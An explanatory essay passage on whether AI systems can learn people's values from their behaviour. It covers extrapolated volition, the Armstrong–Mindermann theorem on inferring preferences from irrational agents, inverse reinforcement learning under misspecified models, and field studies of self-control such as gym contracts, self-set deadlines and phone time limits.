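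To use this formula, a system would first need to know S well enough to predict how Dana would change. A record of her choices would not be enough, because people who make the same choices may respond differently to the same argument. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might have a complete readout of each person's brain state, or at least an approximate model of their mind. The system would then have to simulate T, which might include years of learning and conversation. Finally, it would have to work out what the resulting person would want for the actual Dana.

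Yudkowsky describes three ways the result could be unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when small differences in Dana's thinking would lead her to different wishes. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone would complain if they got a banana and also if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. If the distance is short, a system could check the result by telling Dana what it predicts she would learn and seeing whether she changes her mind as expected. She could not understand a result that was a long distance away, and nobody could observe the ideal Dana to see whether the system had got her right.

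He therefore wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it may be a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would leave the problem unresolved and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

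Programmers would still have to choose T. Yudkowsky admitted that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". He hoped that a satisfactory first procedure could find the procedure people would prefer and replace itself with that one. But he recognised that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standards.

### Whether there is one informed viewpoint

David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that a fully informed self may be impossible. To compare two lives fairly, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel pointed out that some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives are open to her has an experience that someone who knows those lives cannot share. Similarly, if Dana already knows the ending, she cannot know what it is like to watch the last episode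 without knowing it.

One could imagine an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end. Sobel doubted that we should put much trust in the judgment of someone who suddenly remembered so many lives. Rosati added that appreciating a way of life takes a certain kind of character. If Dana changed enough to appreciate every life she could lead, she might become so different a person that her present self would have no clear reason to care what that person wanted.

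A natural reply is that an adviser only has to know about the options at stake. Dana has gone to bed at eleven and at one many times, so she could compare the two without living anyone else's life. This reply works for her bedtime, but less well for choosing a career or deciding whether to have children. The objection is most serious for Yudkowsky's proposal, which would extrapolate what everyone alive wishes for the whole future.

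### Two idealisations of Dana

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that a person's values depend on what they would want on reflection, but he argues that there may be many equally good ways to reflect, with different results. Suppose an altruist learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn them into an egoist. An ideal version of them that had read everything would therefore be an egoist. The altruist might call this change brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it an insight afterwards. Knowing all the facts doesn't settle which description is right, because the dispute is about what to value in light of the facts.

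Even two procedures made of the same steps can disagree if the steps come in a different order. Suppose that Dana's desire to watch videos has a strength of 6 and her desire to be rested has a strength of 4. She wishes she were less drawn to videos. She has this wish only because her father despised idle evenings, but she doesn't know that, and she would reject the wish if she did. We can idealise her in two steps. One gives her all the relevant facts, including facts about her motives. The other weakens any desire that she wishes were weaker, which would reduce her desire to watch from 6 to 1.

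| | Weaken unwanted desires, then inform | Inform, then weaken unwanted desires |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | watching 6, rest 4 | watching 6, rest 4 |
| After one step | watching 1, rest 4 | watching 6, rest 4, and she no longer wishes she wanted it less |
| After both steps | watching 1, rest 4 | watching 6, rest 4 |
| Advice to the actual Dana | stop at 11 | keep watching |

If the procedure weakens her desire first, she later learns where her wish came from and rejects the wish, but she doesn't start caring about the videos again. As an adviser, she knows how much the actual Dana enjoys them but gives that enjoyment a weight of only 1. If the procedure gives her the facts first, she drops the wish straight away, so there is no unwanted desire left to weaken.

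Both of the resulting advisers know all the facts and have consistent desires that they approve of, and each could defend the procedure that produced her. The adviser who wants Dana to stop might say that the other is still under the influence of the app. The adviser who wants her to keep watching might say that the other let her father decide. The numbers are invented, but the problem can arise whenever one step removes something that another step would have given Dana a reason to keep.

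Yudkowsky does specify an order for part of his procedure. The AI would first ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count towards his volition, and then what that volition supports. This order doesn't settle Dana's case, because she would give different answers at different times. Today she would say her desire for videos shouldn't count for much, and the AI would conclude that she should stop. After learning about her father, she would say it should count in full, and the AI would conclude that she should watch.

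One could let Dana choose the procedure. If she chooses as she is now, she may choose badly, and she may be as divided about procedures as she is about videos. If an ideal Dana chooses, someone must first decide how to idealise her. Requiring the ideal self to approve of the procedure is not enough, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

A defender can reply, as Carlsmith allows, that most reasonable procedures may lead to similar results, or at least agree on a good deal. Dana's two advisers disagree about one in the morning, but neither would want her to watch until five. A system could rely on such agreement, much as Yudkowsky wanted his AI to be readier to prevent things than to bring them about. But it would have no answer about the two hours on which Dana needs help. Carlsmith concludes that people can't always discover what they would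 value on reflection and defer to it. Sometimes they have to decide which of their possible selves to listen to, and in doing so they partly decide what to value. If that is true of Dana, there may be no fact about what she values on this point for a system to learn until she decides.

### Whether a coherent person could want the wrong things

Realists have a different objection to this view, which would remain even if every procedure for reflection gave the same answer. A person could be fully informed and perfectly consistent and still want something terrible, such as to cause as much suffering as possible. The view implies that this person should cause suffering, whereas a realist would say that they are mistaken about what matters.

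Williams accepts a milder version of this result. Someone may need medicine but have no interest in taking it, and this may not be due to any false belief. If nothing they care about would lead them to want it, Williams says they have no internal reason to take it. He thinks such cases are much rarer than they seem, because people who say they don't care about their health usually do care at some level. He also points out that we can still criticise people who lack the motives we think they should have, for example as cruel, selfish or imprudent. But he thinks it is "bluff" to add that they are being irrational.

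Smith tries to avoid this result. He thinks that rational people would revise their desires to make them more coherent and unified, for example by adopting a general desire that justifies several specific ones, and that all fully rational people would eventually arrive at the same desires. If so, the person who wants to cause suffering must have made a mistake. Smith needs this agreement because he wants moral judgments to be both objective and motivating for rational people. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) discusses this combination in detail. Such agreement would also make value learning easier, because a system that correctly idealised one person would have learned the standards that apply to everyone.

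In a review of Smith's paper, Overton (1996) sees no obvious reason to expect such agreement. Many different sets of desires could be equally coherent, and making someone's desires more coherent might leave some arbitrary ones unchanged. Dana's two advisers, for example, both have coherent desires, so coherence doesn't favour either of them.

David Enoch has asked why anyone who rejects realism should idealise people's desires at all. We trust someone with good eyesight and an accurate clock to tell us the time because there is a correct time and they can easily discover it. If there is no independent fact about what Dana should do, it is less clear why being informed, calm or consistent would make her a better judge. Part of an answer is that better information helps people get what they already want, as it would help Fred avoid the disappointment of an empty box. But this justifies correcting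 only mistakes about how to satisfy existing desires. It doesn't explain why Dana's wish to want videos less should count for more than her desire to watch them, or why her judgment when calm should override her judgment when excited.

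## Can values be told apart from mistakes by watching behaviour?

Even if everyone agreed that Dana's values are the ones she stands by when calm, a system would still have to infer them from her behaviour. The noisily rational model can explain her record of late nights in two opposite ways, with either a positive or a negative λ. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither a better model nor more data can settle the matter unless the system also makes assumptions that it cannot get from behaviour.

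### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person values, and the planner p is the process, rational or not, that turns R into a policy π. The planner contains all of the person's biases. A system can observe π but not the pair behind it. A pair is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π, which makes it a possible explanation of what the person does.

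They assume that the system already knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation. For Dana, this includes whether she would accept an offer at 11 am to lock the app that night. It also includes what she would say if someone asked her at midnight, because talking is behaviour too.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So nothing Dana does or says can rule out any reward function, even one that depends only on the colour of her socks. Her behaviour does little to restrict the planner either, since it rules out only planners that don't produce π for any reward function.

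Three compatible pairs are so simple that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

| What Dana wants | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does | 1 for her actual choice, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The opposite, and she always fails | −1 for her actual choice, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
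| Nothing | 0 for everything | Produces her policy whatever the reward |

On a late night, these three pairs imply, respectively, that she wants to watch, wants to stop, and wants nothing. All three predict her behaviour perfectly.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they do less harm. Adding the same number to every score, for example, is harmless. If someone always acts optimally, a system can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by watching them in enough different situations. That doesn't work when the planner is unknown, because each new situation only shows more of the policy that every compatible pair already explains.

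The possible cost is large. Regret is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy that a system actually follows:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi_s, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi_s}$$

Here π_s is the system's policy, and both values are measured by R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for systems with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the system follows,

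$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi_s, R) \ \geq\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ \max_{\pi',\,R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Some reward function would make the system's policy at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done. Suppose an app has to decide whether Dana watches or stops tonight, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If the app makes her stop when watching is worth 1 and stopping −1, she loses 2 points, the most she could lose. She also loses 2 if it lets her watch when the values are reversed. The app can limit her expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, but no policy can guarantee less. Because this bound concerns the worst case, it shows that Dana's behaviour can't rule out the app doing badly, not that the app will do badly.

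### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The planner that ignores its reward function looks like the kind of contrived explanation that Occam's razor should remove. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a measure called Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument runs as follows:

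1. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only a short addition to produce the policy, because it just has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program that produces the policy needs only a short addition to produce any of the three degenerate pairs. For the pair on which Dana wants nothing, it adds a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore it.
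3. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

Suppose the shortest program for Dana's policy has 1,000,000 bits and each addition takes at most 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If an accurate account of Dana took 1,000 bits more than a degenerate one, the prior would make it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely. Both accounts predict everything she does, so no observation would change that ratio.

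Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its negative. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Suppose Dana in fact values being rested but discounts hyperbolically. On the negated account, she values being tired and plans, with the same discounting, for the opposite of what she values. This account predicts the same behaviour in the evenings and the same remarks at midnight, and it is only two minus signs longer.

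These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the accurate account of Dana is the single character "0" and every other account is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take little code. Nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, but choosing one with the answer built in would be an odd way to defend Occam's razor. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much, because the planner that ignores its reward function runs about as fast as the policy itself.

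They argue, but do not prove, that an accurate account would be *more* complex than the degenerate ones. Such an account would have to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would therefore contain a lot of information, but much of it might already be in the policy. A better argument is that the policy doesn't determine which actions were mistakes. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people change their minds about which choices are rational, sometimes because of the order of the questions. Their last argument, that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple method, is weaker, as they acknowledge. Even if they are wrong about the complexity, the mirror-image result still holds.

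Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. They treat the reward function as the "ought" and behaviour as the "is". The comparison is loose, since on most views what Dana values is a fact about her. It fits the planner better, because calling a planner biased means saying that some actions were mistakes. And if reasons don't depend on what people want, we could know Dana's true reward function and still not know what she ought to do.

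Because the theorem concerns behaviour alone, a system might do better by looking at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She might call because she wants his money and judges her chances by the cards, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and judges her chances by his confidence. If we could read Alice's thinking as computer code, we could see whether it called when her estimated chance of winning was above or below a half. But we would first need to know which part of the code represented that estimate, and this is hard to establish in a human brain.

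### A biased user in one world and an unbiased user in another

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a much more ordinary person than the absurd planners the theorem allows. The user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed chance of success, and learns from the results. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and takes the option with the highest, a method called Thompson sampling. The observer knows the user's method but sees only the choices, not their outcomes.

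Suppose Dana chooses between comedy channels, and μ is the chance that a video from a given channel is funny. A user with a fixed bias perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. So the channel seems to succeed at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

If Dana recognises every funny video (u = 1) but remembers 4 in 10 of the dull ones as funny (v = 0.4), a channel that is funny half the time seems to her to be funny 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70 per cent of the time. She will choose as an unbiased person would if the channel really were funny 70 per cent of the time. Both start with the same beliefs, have the same chance of remembering a video as funny after each choice, and update in the same way, so their choices have the same probabilities however long the observer watches.

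Biechy and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of up to 800 choices. Several statistical classifiers, including an approximation to the best possible one, identified biased users 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In one test setting, u was 0.3 and v was 0.8, so the user mistook most successes for failures and most failures for successes. A channel that is funny 80 per cent of the time then seems funny 40 per cent of the time, and one that is funny 30 per cent of the time seems funny 65 per cent. Dana would come to prefer the worse channel, and an observer who assumed she was unbiased would recommend more of it.

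Seeing the results as well as the behaviour would help an observer, and in the simulations an observer who saw both learned which users were biased. How much this helps depends on what a system can measure. For example, a watch can record how long Dana sleeps, but only Dana knows whether she found a video funny.

Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, where the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Some biased users choose a worse option forever. An observer can expose this bias by making the favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user switches to another option, but a biased user who is already confident enough keeps seeing successes and stays. In the simulations, this separated the two kinds of user almost completely after 16 rounds if the observer could also dictate the user's choices, and after 27 if not.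 The mathematical guarantee for the same case required 260 rounds.

Forced failures do not expose every bias. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), a forced failure looks the same to them as to an unbiased user. Biechy and colleagues proved that no scheme of forced failures can identify such a user. In the example with v = 0.4, Dana would mistake some forced failures for successes, so Dana's behaviour would differ from an unbiased person's, but nobody has yet worked out which interventions would reliably separate the two. It is also an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

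Biechy and colleagues think that 16 failures in a row are far too disruptive for real users and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They tested only simulated users.

All of these biases distort what a person believes, so none of them is akrasia. A user who mistakes dull videos for funny ones does what they think best but is wrong about the facts. Socrates thought this was true of everyone who seemed to be overcome by pleasure. Dana's beliefs about her usual evening are accurate. If an app secretly made her favourite channel dull, she would notice and lose interest, and the test would classify her as unbiased, even though she would still be acting against her better judgment whenever the videos were good.

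### What the ways out assume

Researchers have several methods for learning from people who make systematic mistakes. Each avoids the theorem by adding an assumption, and the important question is whether that assumption is true of the person.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, without specifying the person's biases in advance. They assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough, because it would hold even for a person who aims for the opposite of what they value in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the person plans close to optimally or that the person's rewards are known in some of the tasks.

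They tested the method on simulated characters in small grid worlds, including hyperbolic discounters and overconfident or underconfident characters. They measured how much of the available reward a system could earn for each character by acting on what it had inferred. The system earned 67 per cent on average if it assumed that the characters were optimal, and 80 per cent if it assumed they were noisily rational. When it learned the planner instead, it earned about 86 per cent if it assumed the characters were near-optimal, and 90 per cent if it was given some of the rewards. With neither the assumption nor the known rewards, it earned about 3 per cent, as expected from the theorem. The networks were also imprecise planners. When the character was optimal, a system that calculated plans exactly earned 98 per cent, while the learned planners earned about 87.

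Neither assumption fits Dana well. A system that assumes she is close to optimal will tend to infer that she loves videos, because otherwise she is failing on 8 nights in 10. It might instead learn how she falls short from a task with a known reward, such as catching an early flight. But she may plan carefully for flights and badly for ordinary Tuesdays. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

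If a system does know how someone is irrational, the irrationality can make their values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who had to merge into traffic. The far-sighted drivers merged the same way whether or not they cared about speed, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their values. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. With four possible reward functions, the most short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify the right one. Similarly, Beth's detour around the donut store revealed both what she wanted and what tempted her.

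The benefit depends on having the right model of a person's biases. When Chan and colleagues modelled systematically biased simulated people as noisily rational, the system sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when the model had the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. The researchers used simulated people partly because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function. An experimenter who asked people what they valued would have to assume that their answers were correct.

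*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact condition for when a system can learn a person's reward function well enough from a wrong model of how that person behaves. Suppose the system only needs a reward function equivalent to the person's own, such as one that ranks all policies in the same order. A wrong model can then be good enough, but only if the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with a reward function equivalent to their own.

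Suppose the model assumes Dana's λ is 1, but she is less reliable and her true λ is 0.5. She then behaves like a person with λ = 1 whose rewards are all half as large. Halving the rewards doesn't change their order, so the model still learns which option she prefers. But if she values sleep more than videos and is akratic, she behaves like someone who values videos more. These two reward functions rank her options differently, so the model learns the wrong preference however much data it has.

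Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. It doesn't always. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, they could take any set of observed actions and construct a person who differs only slightly from the model but has a very different reward function. These imaginary people deviate from the model at exactly the actions that the system happens to observe, so real people are unlikely to resemble them. Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues proved that the expected error has a limit:

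$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^{*}\|^2 \ \leq\ \frac{2}{c}\, D(\pi^{*}, \tilde{\pi})$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters. D measures how far the person's behaviour departs from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations they meet, so halving D halves the limit. The constant c comes from the extra condition, which is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person turn away from it. The same pattern appeared in simulations and in a lunar landing game with human players.

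This is reassuring if the model of the person is nearly right. But a noisily rational model is not nearly right about an akratic Dana, who chooses the worse option more often than random error can explain. The proof also assumes that a system with the correct model would find a single best-fitting reward function, so it does not address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Two papers from May 2026 relax the assumption that the person acts optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from several people, none of whom needs to be close to optimal. It assumes that they share one reward function and that the system knows a limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy. The system discards every reward function under which someone would fall short by more than their limit. In one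 test, 20 simulated travellers each knew only one of 20 shortcuts. The error, measured by how far the true best policy fell short under the inferred reward, dropped from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with all 20. It stayed at about 0.55 with a standard method based on noisy rationality.

It is hard to know the right limit for Dana. If sleep is worth 1.5 points more to her than watching videos, she loses 1.5 points on the 8 nights in 10 when she watches, or 1.2 points a night on average. A limit of 1 would rule out her true preference. A limit of 1.2 would allow it, but would also allow her to prefer watching by as much as 6 points, since she would then lose an average of 1.2 points a night by going to bed early on the other 2 nights in 10. Other people's early nights could narrow this range only if those people valued sleep and videos as she does. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting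 the limits by trial and error when nobody knows them, but that requires some other way to recognise a good result.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. It assumes that the person's mistakes fade with experience. If the system knows only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option they like best by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. It cannot learn how much they like the others, because someone who always picks thrillers may hate comedies or like them just as much as thrillers. If the person instead settles into noisily rational behaviour, the system can recover the full reward function, apart from an added constant, with an average error that shrinks over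 time. Dana's lapses don't fade, so a system that treated her as a learner would take her late nights as evidence of what she had learned to like.

### How people read each other

People seem to solve this problem every day. Dana's flatmate hears her complain in the morning, notices that she has moved the charger, and concludes that she wants to sleep but keeps failing to. Most people who knew the same facts would agree. This is hard to explain if behaviour fits every reward function.

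Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too. People often agree in their judgments about each other, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, concern which values people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The flatmate probably assumes that people like to be rested, that morning complaints are sincere, and that nobody fails at everything they attempt. The last assumption alone rules out the account on which Dana always does the opposite of what she wants.

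However, two observers can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a mistaken assumption. If the flatmate switches off the Wi-Fi at 11 and Dana thanks her the next day, this confirms the flatmate's view only for someone who assumes Dana meant it. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so a system's designers may have to decide whose assumptions to use.

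A system could learn to predict what people say about each other's values, just as it can predict any other behaviour. But it would still have to assume that what they say is evidence of what someone values. This assumption may be reasonable, and it makes ordinary data much more informative. For example, the system can then treat Dana's 11 am request for a lock as some evidence that her behaviour at 11 pm doesn't reflect her values.

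Three of the main accounts of Dana's evenings each come with a different assumption of this kind. Someone who thinks choices show what a person values assumes that her planner is nearly rational. Someone who thinks she acts against her better judgment assumes that what she says at midnight is sincere. Someone who thinks she should do what she would want on reflection gives most weight to what she would say after learning more. All three could accept the same complete record of her behaviour, so they would have to defend their assumptions with something other than that record.

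## What studies of self-control show about choices

Suppose Dana pays £2 at 11 am for an app that will lock her laptop at 11 pm. Paying makes sense only if she expects to do something at 11 pm that she now wants to prevent. If she simply preferred videos to sleep, the lock would only get in her way. If she preferred sleep and expected to act on it, she could close the laptop herself for free. Her record of late nights could not have shown that she wanted to prevent them.

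Researchers look for conflicts between what people desire and what they judge best by offering them restrictions on their own later choices, comparing their predictions about their behavior with what they do, and asking them to rate the things they clicked on. Someone with settled preferences and accurate self-knowledge would turn down restrictions that have a downside, predict correctly on average, and choose what they rate highly.

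Akrasia requires acting against a judgment the person holds at the time, so a mismatch between what people choose and what they say they should choose does not prove it. Researchers mostly question people before or after they choose, so their results are better evidence that people's judgments change over time than that people act against their current judgment.

### Deadlines that people set for themselves

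For two decades, the best-known experiments on self-imposed restrictions were those in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 because of evidence that someone had tampered with the data, so its results can no longer be relied on.

In the first experiment, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class chose their own deadlines in advance and lost 1 per cent of a paper's grade for each day it was late. Choosing the last day of the course for all three papers carried the least risk of a penalty, and students could still hand them in early. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that only 27 per cent did so, and that grades averaged about 89 with imposed deadlines and 86 with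 chosen ones. In the second experiment, 60 students proofread three texts, each containing 100 errors, for 10 cents per error found, minus $1 for each day late. Those with evenly spaced deadlines supposedly found 136 errors on average, those with a single final deadline only 71, and those who set their own deadlines a number in between.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) reported in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, on the blog Data Colada, that 18 of the 20 people with a single deadline had a "twin" in the data, who had found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they showed that 13 of 49 final grades in the class with chosen deadlines did not follow the formula that produced all the others, and 12 of the 13 changes favoured the paper's hypothesis. Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data for the published studies,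 called the evidence convincing and asked for the paper to be retracted. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, Ariely said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened.

In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people and double the pay. Among participants who could set their own deadlines, about nine in ten chose binding ones for each text. On average, they set the first deadline 11.6 days earlier than they had to. But neither self-set nor evenly spaced deadlines had a detectable effect on how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Many people never finished, and even those with evenly spaced deadlines submitted only 52 per cent of the texts.

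Deadlines can also do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe an earlier experiment by Burger and colleagues, who offered people $95 for studying in a particular place for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded without intermediate deadlines, but only about 40 per cent did when they had to log around 12 hours a week.

People ask for deadlines, but the deadlines may not help them. Similarly, Dana's request for a lock at 11 am would not show that the lock would get her to bed, since she might pick up her phone instead.

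### Gym members who expected to go more often

People also make expensive choices based on wrong predictions of their own behaviour. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, which worked out to over $17 per visit, while a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 per visit. Eighty per cent of these members would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average member missed out on about $600 in savings over the whole membership.

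People might accept this cost because they dislike paying each time, because a salesperson pressed them to join, or because they wanted a contract that made each visit free, so that the price would never put them off going. But none of these reasons explains why members predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.2. DellaVigna and Malmendier think that members were overconfident, either about their future self-control or about how easily they would fit exercise into their lives. Only the first kind of overconfidence involves anything like akrasia, because failing to foresee a busy spring at work is an ordinary mistake.

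Overconfidence would also explain why monthly members were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, even though they paid extra to be able to cancel at any time. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract.

In a trial that Quartz reported, 836 new gym members also overestimated how often they would go. They predicted an average of three visits a week, but went twice in the first week and about once a week after two months. Modest payments for attending made no significant difference.

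An observer who saw only the gym contracts would overestimate how often members go. At $70 a month, membership is cheaper than the ten-visit pass only for someone who goes more than seven times a month. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that an economist who assumed members predicted their attendance accurately would have inferred that they went at least twice a week, about double the true figure. Choices depend on what people expect as well as what they value, so a system that infers values from choices alone can be wrong even about a carefully considered purchase.

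### Limits on phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a field experiment on digital habits. The researchers recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020 and analysed data from the 1,933 who completed the study. An app on each person's phone recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. This time averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

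Before any treatment, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Almost all the others said they used them too much and, on average, wanted to cut their use by 34 per cent.

In a 12-week study, researchers gave a random 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes to the limits took effect the next day. Some participants could "snooze" a limit, usually after a delay, and others could not. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78 per cent still had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use in the last three weeks. The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. When offered money to give up the tool for three weeks, participants valued keeping it at $4.20 on average.

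Participants without the tool also underestimated their future use in every survey, by about 6 minutes a day on average, although the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. The error is small, but like the gym members' error, it leans towards what people say they want. They expect to use their phones less and exercise more than they do, and random errors would not consistently lean this way.

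A separate treatment tested whether use is habit-forming. For three weeks, a quarter of the participants could earn the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. Because using an app less today makes people want it less later, Allcott and colleagues estimate that eliminating self-control problems would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) restate these findings for policymakers in *Digital addiction*.

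The estimate of 31 per cent depends on an assumption about which of a person's preferences to count. Let *u*(*x*) be the value that someone places in advance on using the apps for *x* hours. In the model, when the time comes, the person chooses as if the value were

$$u(x) + \gamma x$$

where γ is the strength of temptation. Allcott and colleagues treat γ as a self-control problem, so they take the advance view as correct. But as with Evans and colleagues' model of Alice and the donuts, the same equations allow the opposite reading. The whole expression could be the true value, and people planning ahead could wrongly subtract γx, perhaps because they feel guilty about their phones or forget how tired they will be in the evening. The 31 per cent would then be the amount of worthwhile use that people mistakenly want to give up.

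The surveys give modest support to the original reading. People with the limit tool were less likely to say they had lost sleep because of their phones or used them mindlessly, and they rated their phones' effect on their lives more highly. However, neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the tool's effect.

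### People who commit to both more and less

When someone accepts a restriction, economists often infer that the person knows they have a self-control problem. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this inference with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants could choose $80 with no conditions, or $80 only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option never pays more than the first, so it appeals mainly to people who want to put pressure on themselves. Forty-nine per cent chose it. The share was 64 per cent when the target was 8 visits and 32 per cent when it was 16.

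Carrera and colleagues then offered participants $80 if they visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these offers too. About half the people who committed to going more also committed to going less, which makes no sense as a strategy for self-control. The researchers checked whether people had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention, and concluded that neither explained the result.

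People may often misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth, or simply like to say yes. In a yes-or-no choice, such errors don't cancel out. If only 5 per cent of people really want a contract and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, 4.5 per cent will accept it correctly and 9.5 per cent by mistake. In total, 14 per cent will accept it, nearly three times the share who really want it.

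Awareness of a self-control problem did not seem to be why people accepted the contracts either. When the researchers showed some participants their past gym attendance and told them that members tended to overestimate their visits, fewer committed to going more. People who know they may fail have good reason to avoid a contract that punishes failure. Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who accepted the 12-visit contract lost the equivalent of $18.69 on average, even after counting the long-run benefits of extra exercise.

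Two findings survive this criticism. First, participants in an early round of the study expected to make about one more visit a week than they did. Second, participants valued each extra visit by their future selves at $1.78, beyond the money it would earn them. This estimate is based on how much they would pay for a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10, the other $2 suggests that she values the reward's effect on her behaviour. People can make errors here too, but in either direction, so the errors tend to cancel out in the average.

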